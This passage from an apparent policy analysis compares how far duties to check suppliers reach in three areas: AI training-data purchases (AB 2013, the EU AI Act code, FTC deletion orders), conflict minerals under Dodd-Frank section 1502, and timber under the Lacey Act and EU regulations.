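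In its compliance guide, the Department of Justice tells companies to "know their data", which means knowing what data they hold on Americans, how they use it and how they market it. *DOJ's Data Security Program*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that full enforcement began on July 8, 2025, with civil and criminal penalties. A wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison. But a lab that buys medical records from an American broker, and keeps them away from covered persons, has no duty under the programme to ask how the broker got them.

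### Disclosure laws and the European code

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish information about the training data of generative AI systems available to Californians. A federal court, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), described the requirement as a "high-level summary" covering at least twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The statute sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

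A developer can comply with the statute without investigating anything. If it trained on SlimPajama, for example, it could name that corpus and its compiler. The statute does not clearly require the developer to find out whether the pirated books in Books3 had reached SlimPajama through RedPajama.

Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's training data law, AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also argued that the law violates its freedom of speech. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Center for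 AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected a ruling later in 2026. The group objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own trade secrets.

If xAI's argument succeeds, the names of a developer's suppliers could become confidential. People whose data passed through a broker would then find it even harder to learn which model it reached.

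The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers must name large public datasets and the domains from which they scraped the most content. For private datasets from brokers and other third parties, a general description is enough unless the dataset is already publicly known, so the purchases that leave the fewest public traces need the least disclosure. A developer that publishes no summary can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

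Europe came closer to requiring supplier checks in the code of practice that accompanies these rules. Developers may sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. The first draft, of November 2024, would have committed signatories to "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for a third party's dataset, and encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with websites that reserve their rights. The third draft, of March 2025, reduced this to reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had followed robots.txt.

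The final code, published in July 2025, dropped the commitment. The crawling rules still in its copyright chapter cover only the signatory's own crawlers and those that others run on its behalf. They don't apply to a developer that buys a finished crawl made for general sale. The *Reddit* ruling left buyers of finished files in a similar position under American anti-circumvention law. Signatories must document how they obtained the rights to third-party data and show this to regulators on request, but they could meet that requirement by describing a contract with the supplier.

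### What contracts add

Where the law doesn't require checks, a developer can still ask its supplier for a warranty and an indemnity, but under either one it can recover only what the supplier is able to pay.

Suppose a broker with $1 million in assets sells a developer 10,000 pirated books and promises to cover any claim. The authors sue, and the developer settles at about the *Bartz* rate of $3,000 a book, or $30 million. The developer can recover at most $1 million from the broker and must bear the other $29 million. It would recover even less if the contract capped the broker's liability at the price of the data, as many commercial contracts do.

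The broker's incentives are just as weak. It can lose no more than $1 million, even if the claim is for $30 million, so it has little reason to pay for checks that would prevent the larger loss. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) argues that people who cannot pay for all the harm they cause take too little care to avoid it. A vendor with few assets also has less to lose by signing a sweeping warranty than a rich one does. Such a warranty may therefore give a buyer reason to doubt that the data is clean.

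Insurance helps if the policy covers this kind of claim. The developer can also hold back part of the price for a set period, though copyright claims may arrive years later.

Audit rights allow the developer to inspect a supplier's records, which could reveal a problem before training starts. They ordinarily cover only the company that signed the contract. To audit further up the supply chain, the developer needs a flow-down clause requiring the supplier to obtain the same rights from its own suppliers. That could work for a data-labour vendor with a few recruiting firms, but it cannot work for a corpus whose earlier compilers posted their files online without signing a contract.

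Provenance standards are meant to keep a record of a dataset's history with the dataset. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published one in 2024. It has fields for who issued the dataset, where and how the data originated, what licence applies and where to find the consent documents. If a field is blank, the buyer at least knows to ask about it. But the supplier fills in the form, and the buyer can't tell from the form alone whether an entry is true.

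### Orders to delete models

The FTC has ordered several companies to delete models along with their training data, because a model keeps working after the data is gone. The first such order, in 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook profiles. It required the company, which had already gone bankrupt, to delete algorithms and equations derived from the data.

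In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had to delete face-recognition models trained on its users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images from its shops' face-recognition system and the models developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

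Those companies had mostly gathered the data through their own services, but the location cases extended the remedy to firms that bought data. Mobilewalla had 120 days to destroy the "data products" it had made from old location data, unless it could obtain records of consent or make the data non-sensitive within 90 days. X-Mode's order has a similar provision, and its definition of data products includes models and algorithms. According to White & Case, the Kochava settlement requires the company to de-identify old data or render it non-sensitive, rather than destroy it.

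Mobilewalla and X-Mode also had to tell customers who had received the data in the previous three years that the FTC wants it deleted, de-identified or made non-sensitive. The FTC required the same of Gravy Analytics. These customers are not parties to the orders, so the notice does not compel them to act. But an AI developer that received the notice could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem, and would have to decide whether to train on the data or keep using a model already trained on it.

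European authorities have a comparable power. According to the EDPB, they can order a developer to erase the unlawful part of a dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset, the model or both. They may consider the gravity of the infringement, the amount of personal data and the technical and financial feasibility of the remedy, and may accept retraining instead.

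Proportionality makes deletion a weaker threat for the largest developers. An authority could justify deleting a small face-recognition model trained entirely on unlawful photos much more easily than a general-purpose model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and had a few thousand unlawful records among its billions of training documents. None of the FTC orders described here involved a large language model. In *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files but kept its models.

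### How far up the chain the duties reach

Suppose a developer buys the Slack archive of the clinic-software startup through a broker, and the archive includes messages about patients. In the United States, AB 2013 might require the developer to mention the purchase in a public summary. The Data Security Program would require checks only if the developer gave a covered person, such as a Chinese-owned vendor, access to the messages. The FTC's supplier programmes would not apply, because the developer is not under an order and the archive is not location data.

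A developer subject to French law would need to make additional checks because the messages contain health data, mainly to establish that patients gave explicit consent. The broker probably has no evidence of consent, and the startup may have none either, because the clinics dealt with the patients. The CNIL doesn't tell the developer to contact each of these organisations, but the developer would have to obtain the evidence from somewhere or leave the messages out.

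The strictest of these rules, in the FTC orders and the CNIL's guidance on consent, require the buyer to establish a fact about the source, but none requires the buyer to identify everyone who has held the dataset. A buyer can sometimes establish that fact without tracing the whole chain, for instance by checking an app's consent screen directly. This is manageable when a supplier draws on fifty apps, and perhaps on a few thousand. For a web corpus with millions of authors, the CNIL asks the buyer only to check that the dataset is not *manifestly* unlawful. The buyer has less to establish as the chain gets longer and more complicated, which gives a supplier of doubtful data a reason to merge it into a larger dataset before selling it.

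## Conflict minerals: reporting rules and smelter audits

Smelters were mixing ore from many mines long before data brokers were merging datasets, and nobody can tell from the finished tin which mines supplied it. Some of that ore comes from the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups tax miners or charge them for access to the pits.

In July 2010 the US Congress tried to cut off this income with section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in products ranging from solder to jewellery. It ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, to require companies that file reports with it to disclose their use of these "conflict minerals". The SEC adopted Rule 13p-1 in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

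The rule allows companies to buy conflict minerals. A company that finds its purchases supported an armed group has to report it but faces no sanction for it, as Kavanagh explains in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. Congress left it to customers and investors to react.

### The steps, in America and Europe

GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes three steps:

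1. The company determines whether it makes a product, or hires someone else to make one, that needs any of the four metals to work or to be produced.
2. If so, it conducts a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" into whether the metal may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country. The inquiry must be in good faith, but the rule prescribes no method.
3. If the company then knows or has reason to believe that the metal may have come from there, and may not be scrap, it must exercise due diligence on the source and chain of custody and file a fuller report.

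The second step requires a company to ask, so it can't avoid the third step by refusing to. But it can ask in good faith, get useless answers and still comply.

Due diligence has to follow a recognised framework. About 94% of the companies that did it in 2023 used the guidance of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's five steps are to set up strong management systems, identify and assess supply chain risks, respond to those risks, have independent auditors check the due diligence of smelters and refiners, and report every year. Unlike under the American rule, companies following the guidance are expected to stop buying where there is a reasonable risk of supporting armed groups.

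The European Union made importers responsible instead. Regulation 2017/821, whose duties took effect in January 2021, requires firms that import more than a set amount of the four metals or their ores each year to follow the OECD steps. It applies to conflict areas anywhere in the world. It does not cover firms that import finished phones, although a phone can contain all four metals. The American rule does cover phone companies, even those many firms removed from anyone who has bought ore. European importers can more easily find out where metal came from, but American phone companies probably have more to fear from bad publicity.

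### Smelters as a choke point

Most American companies start by surveying their suppliers, usually with a standard form. One company may have about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. According to GAO, 42% of the companies that surveyed suppliers in 2023 reported that some did not respond, and 43% of all filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers.

Auditing smelters, which extract metal from ore, and refiners, which purify it, is easier than auditing every mine or manufacturer. Congo alone has an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 mines for the four minerals, and the metal ends up in a vast number of products, but relatively few plants process it. The smelter is also usually the last firm to receive ore in separate consignments, so its purchase records may be the last that connect metal to a mine. A single audit there can serve every manufacturer further down the chain.

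The best-known audit scheme is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP), run by an industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative. Independent assessors examine a smelter's management and buying practices, and the scheme publishes a list of smelters that meet its standard. Manufacturers compare the list with the smelters their suppliers have named. About 79% of filers in 2023 reported using data from such a scheme, and 42% gave the number or percentage of their smelters that met the RMAP standard. Each company's smelter figure covers only its own supply chain, so adding the figures up would not give the share of the world's smelters that take part.

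Audit schemes are voluntary, and some smelters have left them, arguing that the SEC rule doesn't apply to many of their direct customers. One person in the industry told GAO that manufacturers may also be putting less pressure on smelters to stay. But one company reported dropping every smelter that did not meet the standard. This kind of choke point works only while enough buyers refuse to deal with smelters outside the scheme.

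Even with a good audit, a manufacturer may not know where its metal came from. Smelters treat their sources as commercially sensitive, and some schemes publish only a combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. Suppliers also tend to list every smelter used across their whole product range. Suppose a headphone maker's solder supplier names 40 smelters, three of which buy Congolese ore. Even if all 40 passed their audits, the headphone maker won't know whether its solder contains tin from Congo. It has learned that its smelters appear to buy responsibly, which is arguably more useful than knowing the country of origin, but the SEC form also covers the country.

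### Ore from other mines

Smelter auditors depend on records made near the mine. In a "bag-and-tag" scheme, ore from an approved mine goes into a bag with a numbered tag, which stays with the ore until export. Tin and tantalum trade associations set up the most widely used scheme, ITSCI.

A bag of ore from a mine occupied by an armed group looks much like a bag from an approved mine, and a tag lets its owner sell the ore on the legal market. In *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), the campaign group Global Witness reported that in the Congolese provinces of North Kivu and South Kivu, ITSCI had allowed ore from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, to be tagged as coming from approved mines. ITSCI rejected the allegations.

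Other evidence suggests that the general problem is real, whoever is to blame. The UN Group of Experts on Congo, which investigates for the Security Council, has found smugglers using traceability documents to launder ore. In December 2023 it reported that due diligence for tin, tantalum and tungsten had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu. Six months later it reported that armed groups still controlled the mineral trade there, and that some of the ore went to Rwanda.

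Inspectors can't easily keep the list of approved mines up to date. Under the regional certification system, a mine with the top rating needs a new inspection every year. A Congolese official told GAO that inspection teams had reached only about two thirds of the country's small-scale mines from 2017 to 2021. Many of the mines are remote, and some are dangerous to visit.

The schemes do detect some abuse. An organisation that supports tracing in Congo, Rwanda and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year and classed 159 as highly serious. These numbers are hard to interpret, because a less careful scheme would have recorded fewer incidents. Visits by outsiders are better evidence. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers from the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian institute, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo. They found armed groups, army units or criminal networks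 interfering at 35% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and 55% of the gold sites. Tracing is much less common for gold, so the difference is consistent with tags doing some good.

### What the companies find out

Yong Kim and Gerald Davis examined the first reports, from more than 1,300 companies, in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (2016). Almost 80% of the companies said they could not determine the country their minerals came from, and only 1% could declare themselves conflict-free with certainty. Companies with larger and more dispersed supply chains were less likely to make that declaration.

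The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since estimated similar figures from samples of filings. The last column comes from GAO (2016) for 2015, later GAO reviews for 2020 and 2022, and the 2024 review for 2023.

| Year of filing | Companies that reached a preliminary view on origin after the first inquiry | Companies that could not determine origin after due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49% | 67% |
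| 2020 | 58% | 44% |
| 2022 | 51% | 53% |
| 2023 | 63% | 62% |

The second percentage covers only companies that went on to due diligence. The 2023 estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the apparent rise since 2022 may be chance. There is little sign of steady improvement, and after a decade of practice most companies that carried out due diligence still could not name the source.

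Companies have made some progress on the question Congress cared about, which is whether their minerals benefited armed groups. In 2015, about 97% of the companies that performed due diligence could not tell. By 2023, 15% reported that they could, and all of them reported that their minerals had not benefited armed groups. The companies with the best records may also have the cleanest suppliers, but a company that finds a link to an armed group has an obvious reason to keep reporting that it cannot tell.

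The rule lets it do so every year without penalty and keep buying. The FTC's InMarket order, by contrast, bars the use of data that has no record of consent.

In a letter to the President, leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), who want to end the rule, cite a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. The dollar figure averages roughly $540,000 for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014.

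### The compelled-speech ruling

The SEC's original rule gave companies a reason to find out where their minerals came from. For the first two years, or four for small companies, they could describe a product as "DRC conflict undeterminable". After that, a company that still didn't know would have had to report, including on its website, that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", which would have sounded like an admission to most readers.

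The National Association of Manufacturers, an industry lobby group, sued. In April 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld most of the rule but struck down this statement, as Posner explains in *SEC Finally Speaks on Conflict Minerals Decision*. The court held that forcing companies to make it violated their First Amendment right to free speech. The majority thought the phrase conveyed moral responsibility for the war in Congo, and so went beyond disclosing facts. The court reached the same result on rehearing in August 2015, two to one. The dissenting judge saw the phrase as a factual description, defined by the statute, that investors could use.

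*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* left in place companies' duties to inquire, exercise due diligence and report what they found. The ruling may matter to xAI's free-speech challenge to AB 2013, since the California law requires developers to disclose facts about their datasets but not to pass judgement on their own products.

The SEC's staff then relaxed the rule further than the court had. In 2014 they announced that companies need not use any of the conflict labels, and that only a company choosing to call a product "DRC conflict free" had to hire an independent auditor. This audit covers the company's own due diligence and is separate from the smelter audits. Only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an independent audit of their due diligence. In April 2017 the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that skipped the due-diligence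 step and the fuller report.

The staff's statement does not bind the SEC's commissioners, so the duty still exists legally. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms that the relief remained in effect for the 2026 filings. Companies still had to make a good-faith inquiry into origin and disclose the result. Many companies do more than the SEC will enforce. About 94% of filers in 2023 performed due diligence, and the water-technology company Xylem (2026) attached a full conflict minerals report to its filing in May. Someone in the industry told GAO that companies keep reporting because of market pressure and fear of losing business.

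The rule was still in force in June 2026, but its opponents were trying to end it through both Congress and the president. In March a House committee had sent a repeal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *119 HR 7085 RH* (2026), to the full chamber. On June 2 the committee's leaders wrote to President Trump, asking him to act without waiting for Congress. The statute lets a president end the requirements once armed groups no longer benefit from the trade, or revise or waive them on national-security grounds. The leaders argue that American firms have left central Africa to avoid the paperwork, and that China has gained influence as a result. They quote a Rwandan official's complaint that the market had become "Africa-free" rather than conflict-free.

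### Effects in Congo

Economists have mostly studied the law's effects by comparing territories in eastern Congo that it was likely to affect strongly with those it was likely to affect less. If violence rose more in the first group after July 2010, they attribute the difference to the law.

Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim used this design in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), which covers the years before 2013. They found that the law increased looting and violence against civilians, and that battles shifted towards gold-mining territories. They argue that an armed group living off a tin mine has a reason to let local people keep working, but turns to robbery when buyers stop buying the tin and it loses that income.

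Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt reached a similar conclusion in *More Legislation, More Violence?* (2018). They estimated that in territories with an average number of gold mines, the law increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%, compared with the averages before it passed. Jeffrey Bloem's *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (2023) estimates that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016. Bloem also found that the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines fell by 42% to 51%. Some miners who lost their jobs may have joined armed groups.

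GAO ran its own analysis on data from July 2004 to December 2022, controlling for lasting differences between territories, events that affected the whole region in a given month, and factors such as mineral prices, rainfall and nearby violence. It found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence. In the average strongly affected territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in any month was 43% to 95% higher than in the six years before the law. The SEC disputed some of the methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its findings. A separate analysis found that the rule probably had no effect on violence in neighbouring countries.

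These estimates combine the effects of the American law, a Congolese mining ban and the reaction of foreign buyers, so they don't isolate the effect of the reporting rule. Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and the researchers used that ban to help define which territories the law affected most. The worst of the disruption came years before any company had filed a report. Wars that broke out in the same provinces for other reasons could also inflate the estimates. In North Kivu, for instance, the rebel group M23 captured the provincial capital in 2012 and began fighting again in 2021.

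The difference between the metals is harder to explain away. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024), by Bok Baik and colleagues, reports that after companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and more likely in territories with an average number of gold mines. The US State Department reported in 2017 that armed groups had become less common around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but that conflict around gold mines had not decreased. In a 2020 study, households in areas with tracing schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers but did not feel any safer.

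The level of violence is also a harsh test of a rule about company reports, because armed groups have other sources of money, including looting, kidnapping and roadblocks. UN investigators reported in 2022 that M23 was making about $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through one border crossing. Experts told GAO they would not expect the rule alone to reduce violence meaningfully. A fairer test is whether armed groups lost control of the mines that produced traceable ore. On that test the evidence is moderately favourable, at least for the period before tracing broke down in part of North Kivu.

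Much of the benefit at those mines seems to have come from shifting harm to people living near gold mines. Gold is valuable and easy to carry and melt, while the other three metals leave the mine with surrounding rock that can help identify their origin. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the SEC rule does not reach. Exporting gold legally from small mines cost 12% to 19% of its value in taxes and fees, depending on the province, according to a 2021 estimate by the non-profit IMPACT. Smugglers avoid both these charges and questions about the gold's origin. Armed groups that could no longer make as much from tin therefore had good reason to fight over gold.

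## Timber: import bans, due care and physical testing

The United States and the European Union ban illegally logged wood, so importers can't report the problem and keep buying, as the SEC's rule lets users of conflict minerals do. The two bans differ in who is expected to check a shipment and in how much not knowing helps a buyer.

### The Lacey Act

Congress passed the Lacey Act in 1900 because poachers were shooting birds in one state and selling them in another. In 2008 it extended the act to trees cut in breach of another country's laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Lacey Act Offenses* (2025) divides the offence into two steps. First, someone illegally takes, possesses, transports or sells the wood. Then that person or someone else imports, exports, transports, sells, receives or buys it.

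A case over imported wood usually starts with a breach of the law where the tree grew. The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* (2020) lists the kinds of foreign law that count, including rules against logging in parks or without a permit, export restrictions and the duty to pay royalties. The breach doesn't have to be a crime in that country, and no court there needs to have ruled on it. In a criminal case, though, American prosecutors have to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, which can be hard when the tree was cut somewhere as distant as Siberia.

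Selling the wood on does not cure the original breach, so the act can reach buyers several firms away from the logger. The U.S. Code's *Penalties and sanctions* and the Congressional Research Service's guide give the consequences, which depend on the buyer's state of mind:

| What the buyer knew | What it faces |
|---|---|
| Nothing, although it took due care | Forfeiture of the wood |
| Nothing, but "in the exercise of due care" it should have known | Forfeiture, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation (before inflation adjustments) or a misdemeanour conviction, with up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine |
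| That the wood was illegal, and it imported or exported the wood or traded in wood worth more than $350 | Forfeiture, plus a felony conviction, with up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |

Forfeiture is a form of strict liability, but the importer loses only the goods. The government only has to show that the wood was more likely than not illegal, and an importer who did everything right still loses what it paid for the wood.

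The act doesn't define due care. A Senate committee explained in 1981 that it meant the care a reasonably prudent person would take in similar circumstances, and that professionals should take more. A zoo curator who knows that Australia restricts reptile exports should check for the permit, but the airline carrying the crate might not know enough to ask. A flooring company with specialist buyers is more like the curator, so it should take more care too.

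Importers must also declare the species, value and quantity of the wood and the country where the tree was cut, even if a factory elsewhere made the product. For many products, an importer that does not know the species or country can list every possibility. These lists give enforcement officers the same trouble as the long smelter lists in conflict-minerals reports. Knowingly making a false declaration is a separate offence, and for imports it is a felony even if the wood is legal.

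### Gibson Guitar

Gibson used Madagascar ebony for its guitar fingerboards. In 2006 Madagascar banned felling ebony and exporting it unfinished, but Gibson's supplier kept buying sawn fingerboard blanks from an exporter there.

In June 2008, a month after Congress amended the Lacey Act, a Gibson employee joined a trip to Madagascar organised by a non-profit. According to the Justice Department, the organisers told the group about the ban and explained that fingerboard blanks counted as unfinished and were therefore illegal to export. The group also visited the exporter that sold to Gibson's supplier, and heard that the wood there was under seizure. The employee reported all this to his superiors. Nobody at Gibson investigated further before the company placed more orders, and four shipments arrived between October 2008 and September 2009.

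In August 2012 Gibson accepted an agreement under which prosecutors would not charge it if it kept to the terms. It paid a $300,000 penalty and gave $50,000 to a conservation foundation. It also gave up its claim to the seized ebony, which came from shipments invoiced at $261,844. Federal agents had also seized Indian rosewood and ebony, but the government returned that wood because it was unclear whether Indian law banned the export. Gibson's chief executive, Henry Juszkiewicz, maintained that the government had unfairly singled out the company and that Gibson had settled to avoid the cost of a trial.

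The compliance programme attached to the agreement is the closest thing to an official description of due care. Before buying foreign wood, Gibson has to question the supplier, research the source country's law for itself, ask for sample documents, decide whether the wood is legal and record how it decided. If it is still unsure, it must find out more or not buy.

Under a wilful-blindness rule, Gibson would have been safer if its employee had not travelled to Madagascar and learned of the ban. A due care standard gives a company less reason to avoid such trips, because the ban was public and a prudent guitar maker would probably have looked it up without going there.

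### Lumber Liquidators

Lumber Liquidators, a Virginia flooring retailer, bought oak flooring from Chinese factories, some of it made with wood from the Russian Far East. According to the Justice Department, the company's employees knew that wood from that region carried a high risk of being illegal, yet the company increased its purchases from factories that used it.

The company had written procedures for spotting illegal wood. Between 2010 and 2013, its staff noticed that it was buying high-risk species from high-risk countries, that some suppliers couldn't produce documents showing a legal harvest, and that others gave false information about their products. The company changed very little in response. It also filed import declarations with the wrong species or country, including one that described Mongolian oak from Russia as Welsh oak from Germany.

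Lumber Liquidators could have discovered one of these failures by adding up its own orders and comparing the total with the logging permit. Russian permits limit how much a logger may cut, and in 2013 the company's imports under one permit exceeded the allowance for Mongolian oak by more than 800%.

In October 2015 Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty to one felony, importing goods by means of false statements, and four misdemeanours under the Lacey Act. The misdemeanours rested on a failure to exercise due care, so prosecutors did not have to prove that any manager knew a particular shipment was illegal. In February 2016 a judge in Norfolk sentenced the company to a $7.8 million fine, about $970,000 in criminal forfeiture and $1.23 million in payments to conservation projects. A related civil forfeiture of more than $3.15 million brought the total to over $13 million, or about 1.3% of a year's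 sales.

The sentence included five years' probation, during which the company had to follow a government-approved compliance plan and submit to independent audits. The old procedures had failed because nobody outside the company checked whether staff acted on their findings, and the audits were meant to provide that check.

### The first placer in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 995/2010* (2010), usually called the Timber Regulation, concentrates checking on one firm in each supply chain, the firm that first puts the timber on the EU market. The regulation bans that firm from selling illegally harvested timber. Before selling, the firm must gather information on the species, country of harvest, quantity and supplier, along with evidence of legality. It must then assess the risk that the timber is illegal and, unless the risk is negligible, reduce it, for example through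 further documents or outside verification.

Traders further down the chain from the importer only have to know whom they bought from and sold to, and keep that information for five years. An importer is usually better placed than a furniture shop to question a sawmill abroad, and one thorough check costs less than ten superficial ones, but all the later traders then depend on that check.

Courts did not always accept official-looking papers. In 2016 a Swedish court ruled that the importer Almträ Nordic could not rely on a certificate from a Burmese trade federation to treat the risk in its teak as negligible. The fine was 17,000 kronor, less than €2,000, which an importer could easily treat as a cost of doing business.

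The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), the Deforestation Regulation, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya as well as wood. The goods must be legal under the law of the country that produced them, and must not come from land deforested after the end of 2020. Wood must also have been harvested without degrading the forest after that date. Whoever first places the goods on the EU market must collect the coordinates of every plot of land they came from, and file a statement that due diligence was carried out and found no more than a negligible risk.

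A firm that can't complete these steps isn't allowed to sell the goods. If a batch comes from 50 plots and the importer can locate only 49, it can't sell the batch, even if the missing plot is legal.

The original regulation also required large firms further down the chain to confirm that earlier checks had been done properly, and made them responsible for the result. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025) removed that duty, partly because the computer system for filing statements was getting far more traffic than planned. Now only the first firm to buy from the company that first placed the product on the market has to collect the reference number of that company's statement. Firms further down the chain only have to keep their suppliers' and customers' details.

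Large downstream firms that receive a well-reasoned, verifiable concern must still check that due diligence took place and hold the goods back unless the risk is negligible. But they have no general duty to look for problems, so a retailer that avoids asking questions stays within the rules until an outsider raises such a concern. The regulation protects the identity of people who bring these concerns to the authorities.

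Each year, national authorities must check at least 1% of the relevant firms for goods produced in low-risk countries, 3% for standard-risk countries and 9% for high-risk ones. The maximum fine for a company must be at least 4% of its annual turnover in the EU, about three times the share of sales that Lumber Liquidators lost.

As of early December 2026, firms do not yet have to follow these rules. The EU first planned to apply them from December 30, 2024, and has since postponed them twice, by a year each time. The European Commission's *Regulation on deforestation-free products* now gives December 30, 2026 for large and medium firms and for small ones that the Timber Regulation already covered. Other small firms have until June 30, 2027. The old Timber Regulation remains in force until the changeover, and will continue until the end of 2029 to govern some timber produced before June 29,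 2023.

The Commission has since adjusted the details without changing the dates. A review in May 2026 did not change the main text, and Baker McKenzie's *EU Commission publishes simplification review of EUDR* (2026) reports that the simplifications should reduce companies' annual costs by about 75% compared with the original rules. Linklaters' *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) explains that in July the Commission adopted a measure removing some products, including leather, from the regulation's scope.

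### Mixing and processing abroad

Loggers can launder wood before it leaves the forest by claiming that it came from somewhere else. In *Fake Legal Logging in the Brazilian Amazon* (2018), Pedro Brancalion and colleagues compared the volumes of valuable trees listed in logging permits with the volumes predicted from forest surveys. The permits greatly overstated the volumes of the most valuable species, and site visits confirmed fraud. A landowner who reports 100 trees but has only 40 gets papers for 60 extra trees, which can be used to cover trees cut illegally in a park. The numbered tags on Congolese ore could similarly be used to cover ore from elsewhere.

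Sawmill workers may cut legal and illegal logs into boards and stack them together. The Deforestation Regulation is meant to prevent this by requiring coordinates for every plot that supplied the wood. Officials can compare the coordinates with satellite images to see whether someone cleared the land. But the images can't show that a particular board came from there, and a dishonest sawmill can supply the coordinates of a well-kept forest.

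Processing in a third country can obscure where timber was harvested. Russian oak that arrives in the United States as Chinese flooring has Chinese invoices and a Chinese manufacturer, so the importer has to ask where the tree grew. Both the Lacey Act declaration and the EU rules therefore require importers to identify the country of harvest.

The EU's risk ratings could still mislead a hurried importer. China and Vietnam are both rated low risk, though they process large amounts of imported wood. Importers of goods produced in low-risk countries can skip the full risk assessment, but only after checking that the wood grew there and that the risk of mixing with wood from elsewhere is negligible. If authorities learn that a firm may be routing riskier goods through a low-risk country, they must act immediately.

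### Testing the wood

A buyer who doubts the papers can test the wood, and the EU rules expressly let inspectors use anatomical, chemical and DNA analysis. The methods answer different questions:

- Wood anatomists examine the pattern of cells under a microscope and compare it with reference specimens. This usually identifies the genus, but often not the species, and reveals little about where the tree grew. An anatomist could easily tell oak from mahogany, but would struggle to separate Mongolian oak from its European relatives.
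- DNA analysis can distinguish closely related species. With enough reference samples it can also suggest a region, because trees in different places differ genetically. Drying, heat and glue damage the DNA, so it works better on logs than on plywood.
- Isotope analysis measures the proportions of heavier and lighter atoms of elements such as oxygen and hydrogen. Rainfall and soil affect these proportions, so a laboratory can compare a board with samples from the place its seller named.

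For *Fraud and misrepresentation in retail forest products exceeds U.S. forensic wood science capacity* (2019), Alex Wiedenhoeft and colleagues used wood anatomy to examine 183 specimens from 73 products bought from major American retailers. They found at least one false or misleading claim about 45 of the products, or 62%. The claims concerned the species or the type of product, such as whether it was solid wood or veneer, so the figure isn't an estimate of illegal logging. The sample was also small. Still, a retailer that doesn't know what species it is selling is unlikely to know which forest the wood came from.

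In the same paper, American experts reported that together they could test 830 specimens a year. At the study's rate of about two and a half specimens per product, that is enough for roughly 330 products. The experts' accuracy ranged from 6% to 92% when Wiedenhoeft and colleagues tested them.

Tests of origin have improved since then. In *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion* (2024), Thomas Mortier and colleagues measured isotopes and trace elements in about 900 wood samples from eastern Europe. Their statistical model could place a sample within roughly 180 to 230 kilometres of where the tree grew. That may expose Siberian birch sold as Polish, but it can't distinguish a legal plot from a neighbouring illegal one. Chemical tests are therefore better at disproving a declared origin than at confirming it. Statistical tests on AI models, the rough counterpart for training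 data, have the same limit.

### Did illegal imports fall?

Jeffrey Prestemon's *The impacts of the Lacey Act Amendment of 2008 on U.S. hardwood lumber and hardwood plywood imports* (2015) used monthly trade data to study wood from South American and Asian countries suspected of widespread illegal logging. After the amendment, imports tended to fall and prices to rise. The American housing market collapsed at about the same time, which should have lowered prices by reducing demand. The price rise therefore fits better with importers turning away cheap illegal wood, though some legal exporters may also have lost sales because they lacked the right papers.

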